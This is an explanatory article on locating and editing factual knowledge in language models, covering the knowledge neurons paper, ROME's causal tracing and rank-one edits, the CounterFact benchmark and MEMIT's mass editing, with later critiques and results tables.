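# Knowledge neurons, ROME and MEMIT: locating and editing facts in language models, 2021 to 2023

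## Facts in a transformer and the knowledge neurons paper of 2021

A language model is a program that predicts words, and it picks up facts as it learns to do this from large amounts of text. Given "The capital of Ireland is", a trained model will continue with "Dublin". That fact must somehow be in the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers tried in three papers to find which parameters hold such a fact and to change it there. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for it in single units of a model called BERT. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, a method that treats a whole weight matrix as the memory and scores far better at rewriting facts. Its successor MEMIT, from October 2022, rewrites thousands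 of facts at once. In January 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the method used to locate facts did not predict where editing them works, which is a reason to doubt that a fact was stored in the weights whose editing changes it.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

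Each layer changes the hidden state in two stages. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so the hidden state at the blank in "The capital of Ireland is ___" can depend on the word "Ireland". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, then processes each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix to produce a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each number in that vector, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. In the version of BERT that Dai and colleagues studied, the hidden state has 768 numbers and the longer vector has 3,072. Each coordinate of the longer vector is a neuron, and its value on a given input is the neuron's activation. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

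Researchers studying this question write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). The format suits experiments because a prompt can supply the subject and relation and leave the model to fill in the object.

### MLP layers as memories

The reason to look for facts in the MLP layers came from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. These layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, yet most research until then had gone into attention. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer with *n* neurons computes

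MLP(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ) vₙ

Here x is the hidden state, f is the nonlinear function, kᵢ is the column of first-matrix weights that feeds neuron i, and vᵢ is the row of second-matrix weights that its activation scales. The better x matches kᵢ, the higher the activation of neuron i, and the more of vᵢ is added to the layer's output. This is almost exactly how a key-value memory works, where a query that matches a stored key retrieves its value.

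Geva and colleagues therefore called kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value. ROME later gave the same two words to larger objects: its key is the whole vector of activations that enters the second matrix, and its value is the vector that the matrix returns. To keep these apart, kᵢ is a neuron's detector below and vᵢ its output vector, while key and value have ROME's meaning. (Attention has keys and values of its own, which are unrelated.)

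To find out what the detectors respond to, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons. For each one they collected the 25 pieces of text that activated it most, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers they more often involved a topic, such as television shows. The researchers also converted each neuron's output vector into a prediction of the next word. In the upper layers, this prediction matched the actual next word of the text that activated the neuron most in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

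However, the patterns in the published examples are types of phrase and topics, not facts about particular things. Single neurons also did not usually determine a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual neuron in it.

The interpretation of the MLP layer as a memory has nevertheless lasted. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer this way, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites the studies that followed, including the editing papers, as strong evidence that MLP layers are "a locus of factual storage".

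### How Dai and colleagues looked for a fact

Dai and colleagues studied facts rather than patterns, using BERT-base, a 12-layer model trained to fill in blanks. If the model could complete "The capital of Ireland is ___", they took this as the sign that the model had stored the fact. They tested it on ParaRel, a dataset with several expert-written wordings for each relation. After dropping relations with fewer than four wordings, they had 34 relations, 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts.

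For each prompt they gave every neuron at the position of the blank a score for its contribution to the right answer. The score uses integrated gradients, a general technique for tracing a network's output back to its parts:

Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄) / ∂w] dα

P is the probability that BERT gives to the correct answer when neuron w has the value in brackets, and w̄ is the neuron's normal activation on that prompt. In words: set the neuron to zero, raise it gradually to its normal value, measure at each point how steeply the answer's probability responds, and add up the responses. A slope taken only at the normal value could mislead, since the curve may have flattened out by then even for a neuron with a large effect. A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so they took 20 equal steps:

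Attr(w) ≈ (w̄ / 20) × the sum, for k = 1 to 20, of ∂P(k·w̄/20) / ∂w

If only the one neuron's activation changes, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability of the answer with the neuron active minus the probability with it switched off. For example, if BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 without the neuron, the neuron's score is 0.15.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues then kept the neurons that scored above one-fifth of the highest score. Some of these may help with grammar or with one particular wording. To remove those, they compared the neurons kept for different wordings of the same fact, assuming that only neurons for the fact would recur across wordings. They first required a neuron to be kept for 70% of a fact's prompts. For each relation, they then adjusted that figure in steps of 5 percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact lay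 between two and five.

The neurons that remain are the fact's "knowledge neurons". There were 4.13 per fact on average, most of them in the top layers. The procedure adjusted itself until the number fell in that range, so the average doesn't show that BERT keeps a fact in about four of its 36,864 neurons. A looser target would have given more.

### What happened when they changed the neurons

Throughout, the paper compares its attribution method with a simpler baseline that ranks neurons by activation alone and then applies the same filtering. The baseline's neurons were much less specific to individual facts. Two facts with different relations shared 1.92 neurons on average under the baseline, against 0.09 under the attribution method. But two facts with the same relation still shared 1.23 out of about four neurons under the attribution method, so some of the neurons it finds seem to be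 tied to "capital of" in general rather than to the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland.

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. With neurons chosen by the simpler method, the probability fell in both cases, by 1.47% and 1.27%. These are relative changes, so an answer at 0.50 would drop to about 0.36, which will often leave it in first place. Some fall is expected, because the neurons were chosen by an attribution score that roughly measures how much the probability drops when a neuron is set to zero. The doubling is a somewhat more independent check, and so is a test on text from outside the dataset. Dai and colleagues collected sentences from the Bing search engine and found an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that contained both subject and object,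 against 0.019 on sentences with only the subject. For (Ireland, capital, Dublin), the neurons responded strongly to a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and weakly to one calling it an iconic destination.

The researchers then tried to rewrite facts. For each relation, they picked ten facts that BERT had learned and chose a wrong answer of the same type for each, such as a different city. From each knowledge neuron's output vector, they subtracted the vector for the old answer, and then they added eight times the vector for the new one. The prediction changed in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer became the top prediction in 34.4%. With randomly chosen neurons, these rates were 4.7% and 0%.

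That is a real effect from about four neurons, but it is harder to judge how much it shows about how facts are stored. Adding a large multiple of a word's vector to the output of any active neuron near the top of the network will push the model towards that word, whatever the neuron did before. Random neurons are a weak control because many of them will barely be active on the prompt. Active neurons with low attribution scores would have been a stricter control.

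A second experiment tried to erase whole relations, with the aim of removing private information from a model. For each of four relations, Dai and colleagues took the 20 neurons that recurred most often among its facts and set their output vectors to zero. They measured the effect in perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. A perplexity of 100 is as bad as guessing evenly among 100 words.

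| Relation erased | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +106.6% | +1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +36.7% | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +128.2% | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | +141.2% | +10.1% |

The damage was fairly selective, but "erased" is too strong a word for it. Doubling perplexity halves the typical probability of the right word, so even for work location the right answers kept about two-fifths of their former probability. For people's birthplaces, BERT's perplexity was 1,450 at the outset, so there was little knowledge to remove.

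### Does a fact have its own neurons?

The filter rests on the assumption that different wordings of a fact use the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption on GPT-2 and two of Meta's Llama models, using three methods of finding knowledge neurons, including Dai's. For each fact, they pooled the neurons found for all its wordings and computed the share found for more than one wording. Under all three methods, 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8B and 42% in GPT-2 fell below their cut-off for consistency. These percentages depend on the choice of cut-off, but even the facts classed as consistent in LLaMA3-8B had an average share below 0.2.

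Editing experiments supported the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues tried to erase facts from LLaMA3-8B by zeroing the weights of the neurons found for one wording of each fact. For inconsistent facts, the erasure carried over to other wordings with a score of only 0.04 out of 1, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts. Zeroing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40 but roughly doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

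The format of a question matters as well as its wording. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) trained a mask to find small sets of neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) that support one fact in one format, such as an open question, a multiple-choice question or a true-or-false statement. They tested four newer models. In OLMo-2-7B, for facts about countries' official languages, switching off the set for one format cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. Because the training rewarded masks for this separation, the result shows that separate sets exist but not how many other sets would work for the same question. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fact is stored in one place.

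### Grammar neurons

Another way to test the name "knowledge neuron" is to apply the method to something other than facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to English grammar in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They gave BERT sentences in which a determiner has to agree with its noun ("those horses", never "that horses") and followed Dai's procedure. They found two neurons, one for the singular "this" and "that" and one for the plural "these" and "those". The plural neuron appeared for every plural determiner-noun pair they tried. Both neurons were in the upper layers, like the neurons for facts.

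Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely and most singular words more likely, including words not used in the search. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not a plural word ("scattered rioting" is good English) but tends to come before plural nouns. The neuron's effect apparently reflects which words tend to occur together, and matches the grammatical rule only roughly.

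The effect on BERT's choices was small. It picked the right determiner in 100% of the basic sentences before the intervention and 94.8% afterwards, the largest drop in the four sets of sentences for which Niu and colleagues give the figure. For facts, they cite other researchers' tests on larger models, where editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases. In Niu and colleagues' own tests, ROME did so in 96% to 100% of cases, though on different data.

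Niu and colleagues conclude from this that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and no knowledge. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the attribution method finds neurons that influence a particular word, whether a fact or a rule of grammar calls for that word. So finding neurons for Dublin does not by itself show that they hold knowledge about Ireland. The small number of flipped choices is weaker evidence, because BERT's confidence in its grammatical choices was almost total to begin with and the intervention removed one neuron.

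### Routing neurons and entity cells

Two papers from 2026 reach opposing conclusions about knowledge neurons. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, argues that they route information rather than store facts. The study examines the last MLP layer of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small and identifies 27 of its 3,072 neurons as a routing system that helps determine whether the layer changes the prediction already forming. Balogh then applied Dai's attribution method to this layer with 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to the routing system, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the routing neurons appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, which would be unexpected if they stored separate facts about Paris, Jupiter and gold. Switching off the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average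 of 8.0 percentage points, with increases in 17 of the 20 cases.

That last result is puzzling because, under this method, removing a neuron with a high positive score should hurt the answer. Either the ranking included neurons with large negative scores, or removing the 20 neurons together has a very different effect from removing them one at a time. The finding also may not apply to the 2021 paper. Balogh examined one layer of one small model, and leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts or route them. In BERT, facts with different relations had almost no knowledge neurons in common, the reverse of what Balogh found.

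Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, provide the best recent evidence that single neurons can matter a great deal for facts. They searched for neurons tied to a person, place or other named thing, regardless of which fact about it the prompt concerns. For each of 200 well-known names, they fed the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and picked the neuron that activated most strongly and consistently at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these "entity cells" were in the first six of 28 layers, far from the top layers where Dai's neurons had clustered.

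Setting the Obama cell to a negative multiple of its activation lowered a measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this kind of test. For the reverse test, Yona and colleagues took 109 questions the model could answer, replaced the name with "X", gave X an average hidden state, and activated the cell for the missing name. A correct answer was then among the model's top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated the wrong cell or none. They chose the activation strength separately for each name, which inflates the result somewhat, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap.

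The result does not carry over well to other models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 40 cells each passed the suppression test, but only 5 of those passed the injection test. It is also unclear whether a cell represents a thing or its name. The same Obama cell turned up for most misspellings of the name, and the same Paris cell turned up across several scripts. But in the published list, the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy.

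Even on the strongest reading of this evidence, the Obama cell seems to identify the subject of the question for the rest of the network, rather than express a particular fact about him as a knowledge neuron in Dai's sense would. It is no more tied to Obama's wife than to his birthplace. Yona and colleagues themselves describe such cells as access points to factual circuits that are spread more widely.

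## ROME: tracing a fact to the middle layers and rewriting it there

In 2022, the ROME paper placed the recall of facts at the end of the subject's name, where Yona and colleagues found their entity cells in 2026. Meng and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Unlike BERT, it processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at a token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The team first looked for the hidden states that matter most when the model recalls a fact, then changed weights in the region they found.

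### Causal tracing

Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". Causal tracing measures how much this prediction depends on each hidden state by running the model on the same prompt under three conditions.

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject's token vectors before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the restored run, they add noise again but put back the clean hidden state at one token and layer before the model continues. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state was enough to bring back the answer despite the noise elsewhere.

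Two differences summarize the result:

Total effect = P_clean(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

Indirect effect = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

The total effect is the damage the noise does, and the indirect effect is the part of that damage that restoring one state repairs. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer produces a map of the states that matter.

Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring states in the top layers at the end of the prompt had a strong effect, as expected, because the model takes its prediction from there. They also discovered a second region with a strong effect, in the middle layers at the last subject token. Restoring a single hidden state there, at layer 15 (counting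 from 0), recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half the total effect.

A hidden state is the sum of what the attention and MLP layers have added so far, so this figure does not separate the two. When the researchers restored them separately at the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. They restored ten neighbouring layers at a time to get these figures, because restoring a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect. The 6.6 points are therefore the combined effect of about a fifth of the model's layers, centred on layer 17.

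A further experiment gives better evidence that the MLP layers are involved. The researchers again restored a hidden state at the last subject token, but held all the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer affected the answer, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not cause this change. The experiment suggests that the middle MLP layers must process the restored state to bring back "Seattle", and that identifying the Space Needle to the rest of the network is not enough.

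Some individual cases also differ from the averages. The decisive token was "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, not the last token of either name. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame", so the model seems to have guessed from the French title rather than recalled a fact about her. In another case, where the model had low confidence in its answer, no part of the name stood out.

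### How far the tracing results hold up

The peak in the middle layers depends partly on the tracing method. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise. The clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared, and across their settings the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings because it produces inputs unlike anything in training, but they do not claim that the original peak was an illusion.

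They also tested the practice of restoring several layers together. With a window of ten layers, the peak was 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one by one. Using a window makes the effect look more concentrated than single-layer tracing does, but this isn't an error, since a block of layers may do something jointly that no single layer does.

The layer that a trace identifies also depends on how the prompt is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Space Needle's location to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL with one prompt and to layer 14 with another. Three differently worded prompts about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 12, 16 and 20. These are only a handful of examples from a software demonstration, but they count against using a trace to pick the one layer that holds a fact.

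The broad pattern has held up better than the exact layer. Meng and colleagues found it in models of up to 20 billion parameters, and *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) still used the same kind of tracing to choose layers 3 to 10 of Google's 26-layer Gemma-2-2B for editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found the same early-to-middle MLP region at the last subject token in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a weaker, more diffuse form of the pattern in two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words using context from both sides.

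The main dispute concerns the Qwen family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed that early MLP layers are important in GPT and Llama models, but found that restoring early attention layers had the larger effect in Qwen-based models. However, the effect barely fell when they held those attention layers at their corrupted values. They attributed this to the test not fully suppressing attention, and when they set attention's outputs to zero instead, the results supported a larger role for attention. Park and Jo also found that early attention contributes in Qwen, but only secondarily. It is unclear, then, whether MLP layers matter more than attention in every transformer.

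### The storage hypothesis

GPT-2 XL processes the last token of "Space Needle" before it reaches "is in downtown", so what the MLP layers compute at that token cannot depend on the prompt being about location. Meng and colleagues proposed that each MLP layer in the middle of the network takes in a hidden state that identifies the subject and outputs properties of that subject that it has memorized. The outputs of these layers add up, and attention in the higher layers later copies the information to the end of the prompt. On this hypothesis, a fact is stored in the middle MLP layers and retrieved when the model processes the last subject token.

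Meng et al. also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. To test this, one can write a false fact into one of these layers and see whether the model uses it as it uses the facts it learned in training. But if any middle layer can store a new fact, a successful edit at layer 18 does not show that the old fact was stored there.

### The edit in three steps

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes only the second matrix, W, of one MLP layer. It treats W as a memory that returns the value Wk when given the key k. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds a key k\* that represents the Space Needle and a value v\* that leads the model to answer "Paris", then changes W so that it returns v\* for k\*.

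To find the key, the researchers run the model on text ending in "Space Needle" and record the vector that enters W at the last subject token. This vector varies with the preceding words, so they put various short random openings before the name and average the resulting vectors. Without the openings, ROME's overall score on their main benchmark dropped from 89.2 to 86.1.

**Finding the value.** No formula gives a vector that means "in Paris", so the researchers search for one by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains models. They replace the MLP layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector z, leave all the weights alone, and adjust z to minimize

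L(z) = average over openings of [−log P_z(Paris | opening + prompt)] + λ × D

Here P_z is the model's prediction with z in place, and λ sets the weight of D. The first part falls as "Paris" becomes more likely. D measures how much z changes the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a", and is meant to keep the Space Needle a tower while its location changes. The search runs for at most 20 steps, and the final z becomes v\*.

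**Inserting the pair.** Many matrices would return v\* for k\*, and most of them would ruin the layer's response to everything else. ROME picks the one that fits the existing keys and values best:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The columns of K and V are the keys and values already in the memory. If W is itself the best fit to them, the solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

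The numerator of Λ is the difference between the desired value and the value W currently returns. The change to W is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. In 2020, David Bau, one of the ROME paper's two lead authors, had worked with other colleagues to alter image-generating networks using the same kind of update.

C is KKᵀ, the uncentred covariance matrix of the keys, which measures how heavily the layer uses each direction in the space of keys. The keys that a trained layer "stores" are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys that arose as the model processed Wikipedia articles. Multiplying k\* by C⁻¹ shrinks its components along heavily used directions, so the update relies more on little-used ones. The formula does not depend on training having made W the best fit, because the same update is also the one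 that least changes the layer's outputs for the keys in K.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let C = diag(4, 1), so ordinary text puts four times as much weight on the first direction as on the second. The key is (1, 1) and the target value is (1, 3).

1. W returns (1, 1) for this key, so the gap is (0, 2).
2. C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), and its product with k\* is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.
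3. Λ = (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6).
4. The update has rows (0, 0) and (0.4, 1.6), so the new W has rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6).

The new matrix returns (1, 3) for the key (1, 1), as intended. Its output changes by 0.4 for the heavily used key (1, 0) and by 1.6 for the rarer key (0, 1). An update without C would have changed both by 1. Counting (1, 0) four times, the sum of the squared changes is 3.2 with C and 5 without it.

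### CounterFact

Meng and colleagues first tried ROME on zsRE, an existing question-answering benchmark. Its edits succeeded 99.8% of the time, but constrained fine-tuning (further training with a cap on how far each weight may move) and other editing methods also did well. The benchmark was also bad at detecting damage, because it checked each edit against one randomly chosen, unrelated fact. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome is more likely to make the model misplace the Louvre than to change the date it gives for a battle.

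They therefore built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes the prompt for making the edit, two paraphrases, and ten prompts about other organizations that really do have their headquarters in Ankara. Three scores follow from these:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the edit's own prompt.
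- Generalization is the same share on the paraphrases.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the old answer, still correct there, remains more probable than the new one.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single low value pulls it down. All three compare only two answers, so "Glasgow" can be more likely than "Ankara" without being the model's first choice. CounterFact also includes prompts for generating longer passages, with measures of how repetitive the text is and how closely it resembles real text about things that share the new property.

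The main comparison used 7,500 CounterFact records and GPT-2 XL. It included two learned editors, KE by De Cao and colleagues and MEND by Mitchell and colleagues, which are separate neural networks trained to turn a requested edit into a change of weights. The researchers tested each editor with and without training on CounterFact.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall score |
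|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| KE trained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
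| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Specificity should be measured against the unedited model, which ranks the correct answer above the new one on 78.1% of the prompts about similar subjects. ROME scores 75.4%, a loss of under three percentage points. Editing knowledge neurons barely improved on the unedited model. KE and MEND spread the new answer to subjects that should have kept the old one, and training them on CounterFact made this much worse because they learned to produce the new answer almost everywhere.

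The difference also shows in longer text. After an edit changing Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the ROME-edited model wrote that Curie worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as the unedited model did. The models edited with KE and MEND both placed Millikan in medicine. The KE-edited model also produced strings of the repeated word "medicine", and the MEND-edited model wrote that Curie discovered the neutron with Henri Becquerel.

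Fifteen volunteers compared passages for 50 edits. When judging which text was more consistent with the false fact, they were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's as constrained fine-tuning's. But they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, which the automatic measure had missed. Some edits also changed more than the intended fact. After an edit naming Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL generated text describing the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

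### Do edits work best where tracing peaks?

These scores show that ROME can write a fact. To argue that it writes facts where the model stores them, Meng and colleagues applied it at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL and compared the results with those from tracing. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalization peaked at layer 18, next to layer 17, where the MLP effect was centred. The researchers took this match as confirmation that tracing had located the stored facts.

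The match is striking, but it shows only that tracing and editing both peak in the middle layers on average over many facts. That could be true even if a fact that traces to layer 10 were no easier to edit there than at layer 18. Peter Hase and colleagues made the fact-by-fact comparison in 2023. Park and Jo tested different layers in newer models and chose where to edit based on the results. They found that edits succeeded over a broad range of layers, and that the best layers overlapped the traced region but did not quite coincide with it.

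The best layer to edit also depends on the editing method. Meng and colleagues searched GPT-2 XL for the layer where each fine-tuning baseline worked best, and chose layer 1 for plain fine-tuning and layer 0 for the constrained version. Both are far below the layer where causal tracing found the strongest effect. If the best layer to edit were simply the one that holds the fact, it should not vary so much between methods.

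Meng and colleagues offered further evidence from editing attention weights at layer 33, where attention has its strongest effect in the traces. The edited model completed the original prompt by putting the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but when it was prompted to explain what the Eiffel Tower was, its output described the tower as a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, the output described it as the symbol of Rome. Meng and colleagues describe this as the difference between saying a fact and knowing it. However, they edited the attention weights by constrained fine-tuning, which also generalized poorly on MLP weights, so the failure may be due as much to the method as to the location.

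An edited fact may also take a different route to the output from one the model learned in training. Benz and colleagues changed Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany with an edit at layer 17, and converted the hidden state after each layer into a prediction. "South" became the top prediction only at layer 42 before the edit, whereas "Germany" was the top prediction by layer 24 after it. This is a single example, and an early answer is perhaps to be expected from a value optimized to produce one word. But it suggests that ROME can strongly promote the new answer without recreating the process that produced the old one.

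### Limits of the method

Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them. It edits one fact at a time, and making many edits required a separate method, MEMIT. The edited model may also produce plausible but invented details about the new fact.

Edits work in one direction only. Changing the model's answer to "The Space Needle is in" does not change its answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so the reverse fact needs a second edit. The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?* reports tests of this limit. After an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 behaved as though nothing had changed unless the prompt contained the tower's name. An edit that made English the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux also failed when the prompt identified her by one of her films. This is as expected,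 because ROME's key comes from the tokens of a name, and a description of the same person produces a different key.

The original experiments also covered only subject-relation-object facts, leaving out logical, spatial and numerical knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the tracing to general rules. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the effects peaked at layers 2 to 4 for a rule's formula and its description in words, and at layers 13 to 15 for particular instances of the rule. Its method therefore edits the two ranges separately instead of making one change in the middle.

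## MEMIT: thousands of edits at once, and what edited models still get wrong

ROME edits one fact at a time, but an outdated model may have thousands of wrong facts. Running ROME repeatedly works badly because each new edit disturbs the earlier ones. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore developed MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). They tested it on GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

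### How MEMIT works

Like ROME, MEMIT treats an MLP layer's second matrix as a memory that returns values for keys, and it makes its edits at the subject's last token. But it allows the matrix to return only approximately the desired value, and it divides the change among several layers.

To choose which layers to edit, the researchers repeated ROME's tracing experiments on 501 facts that GPT-J knew. Holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values considerably weakened the effect of restoring hidden states up to layer 8, so they chose layers 3 to 8.

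**Fitting old and new facts together.** Forcing a matrix to return thousands of new values exactly could badly distort its output for everything else. MEMIT accepts some error on both sides and keeps the total small:

minimize ‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

K₀ and V₀ hold the keys and values already in the memory, and K₁ and V₁ hold the new ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives Ŵ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ. If the original matrix W was the best fit to the old pairs, then WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ, and subtracting this leaves a formula for the change Δ = Ŵ − W:

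Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁ and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ

R is the gap between the values the researchers want and the ones W currently returns. They estimate C₀ from sample text as in ROME, but multiply the average by a number λ (15,000 for GPT-J), which sets how heavily the old facts count. Raising λ improved specificity but lowered efficacy and generalization.

Suppose the matrix is a single number, the new key is 1, the wanted change is 2, and the old keys have a weight C₀ of 1. MEMIT changes the matrix by 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1, while ROME would change it by the full 2. ROME's squared error is 4 on the old facts and 0 on the new one, while MEMIT's is 1 on the old facts and 1 on the new one.

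**Dividing the change among layers.** For each fact, gradient descent finds a change to the hidden state at layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. MEMIT then edits the layers in order, starting at layer 3. At each layer, it measures how far the hidden state at layer 8 still is from its target and divides that distance by the number of layers left to edit, which falls from 6 at layer 3 to 1 at layer 8. If the distance is 12 and each layer delivers its full share, layer 3 contributes 12/6 = 2 and leaves 10, layer 4 contributes 10/5 = 2, and so on, so all six contribute equally. In practice, a layer usually falls short because the least-squares fit is a compromise, and the shortfall passes to the layers above.

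The researchers chose the even split to keep the change in each layer small, so it isn't evidence of how GPT-J had distributed the original fact. They found that editing late MLP layers, or attention instead of MLP layers, worked considerably worse.

### Ten thousand edits

The main test inserted 10,000 false facts from CounterFact. Efficacy, generalization and specificity again compare the probabilities of the old and new answers.

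| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, no edit | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 23.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 82.0 |

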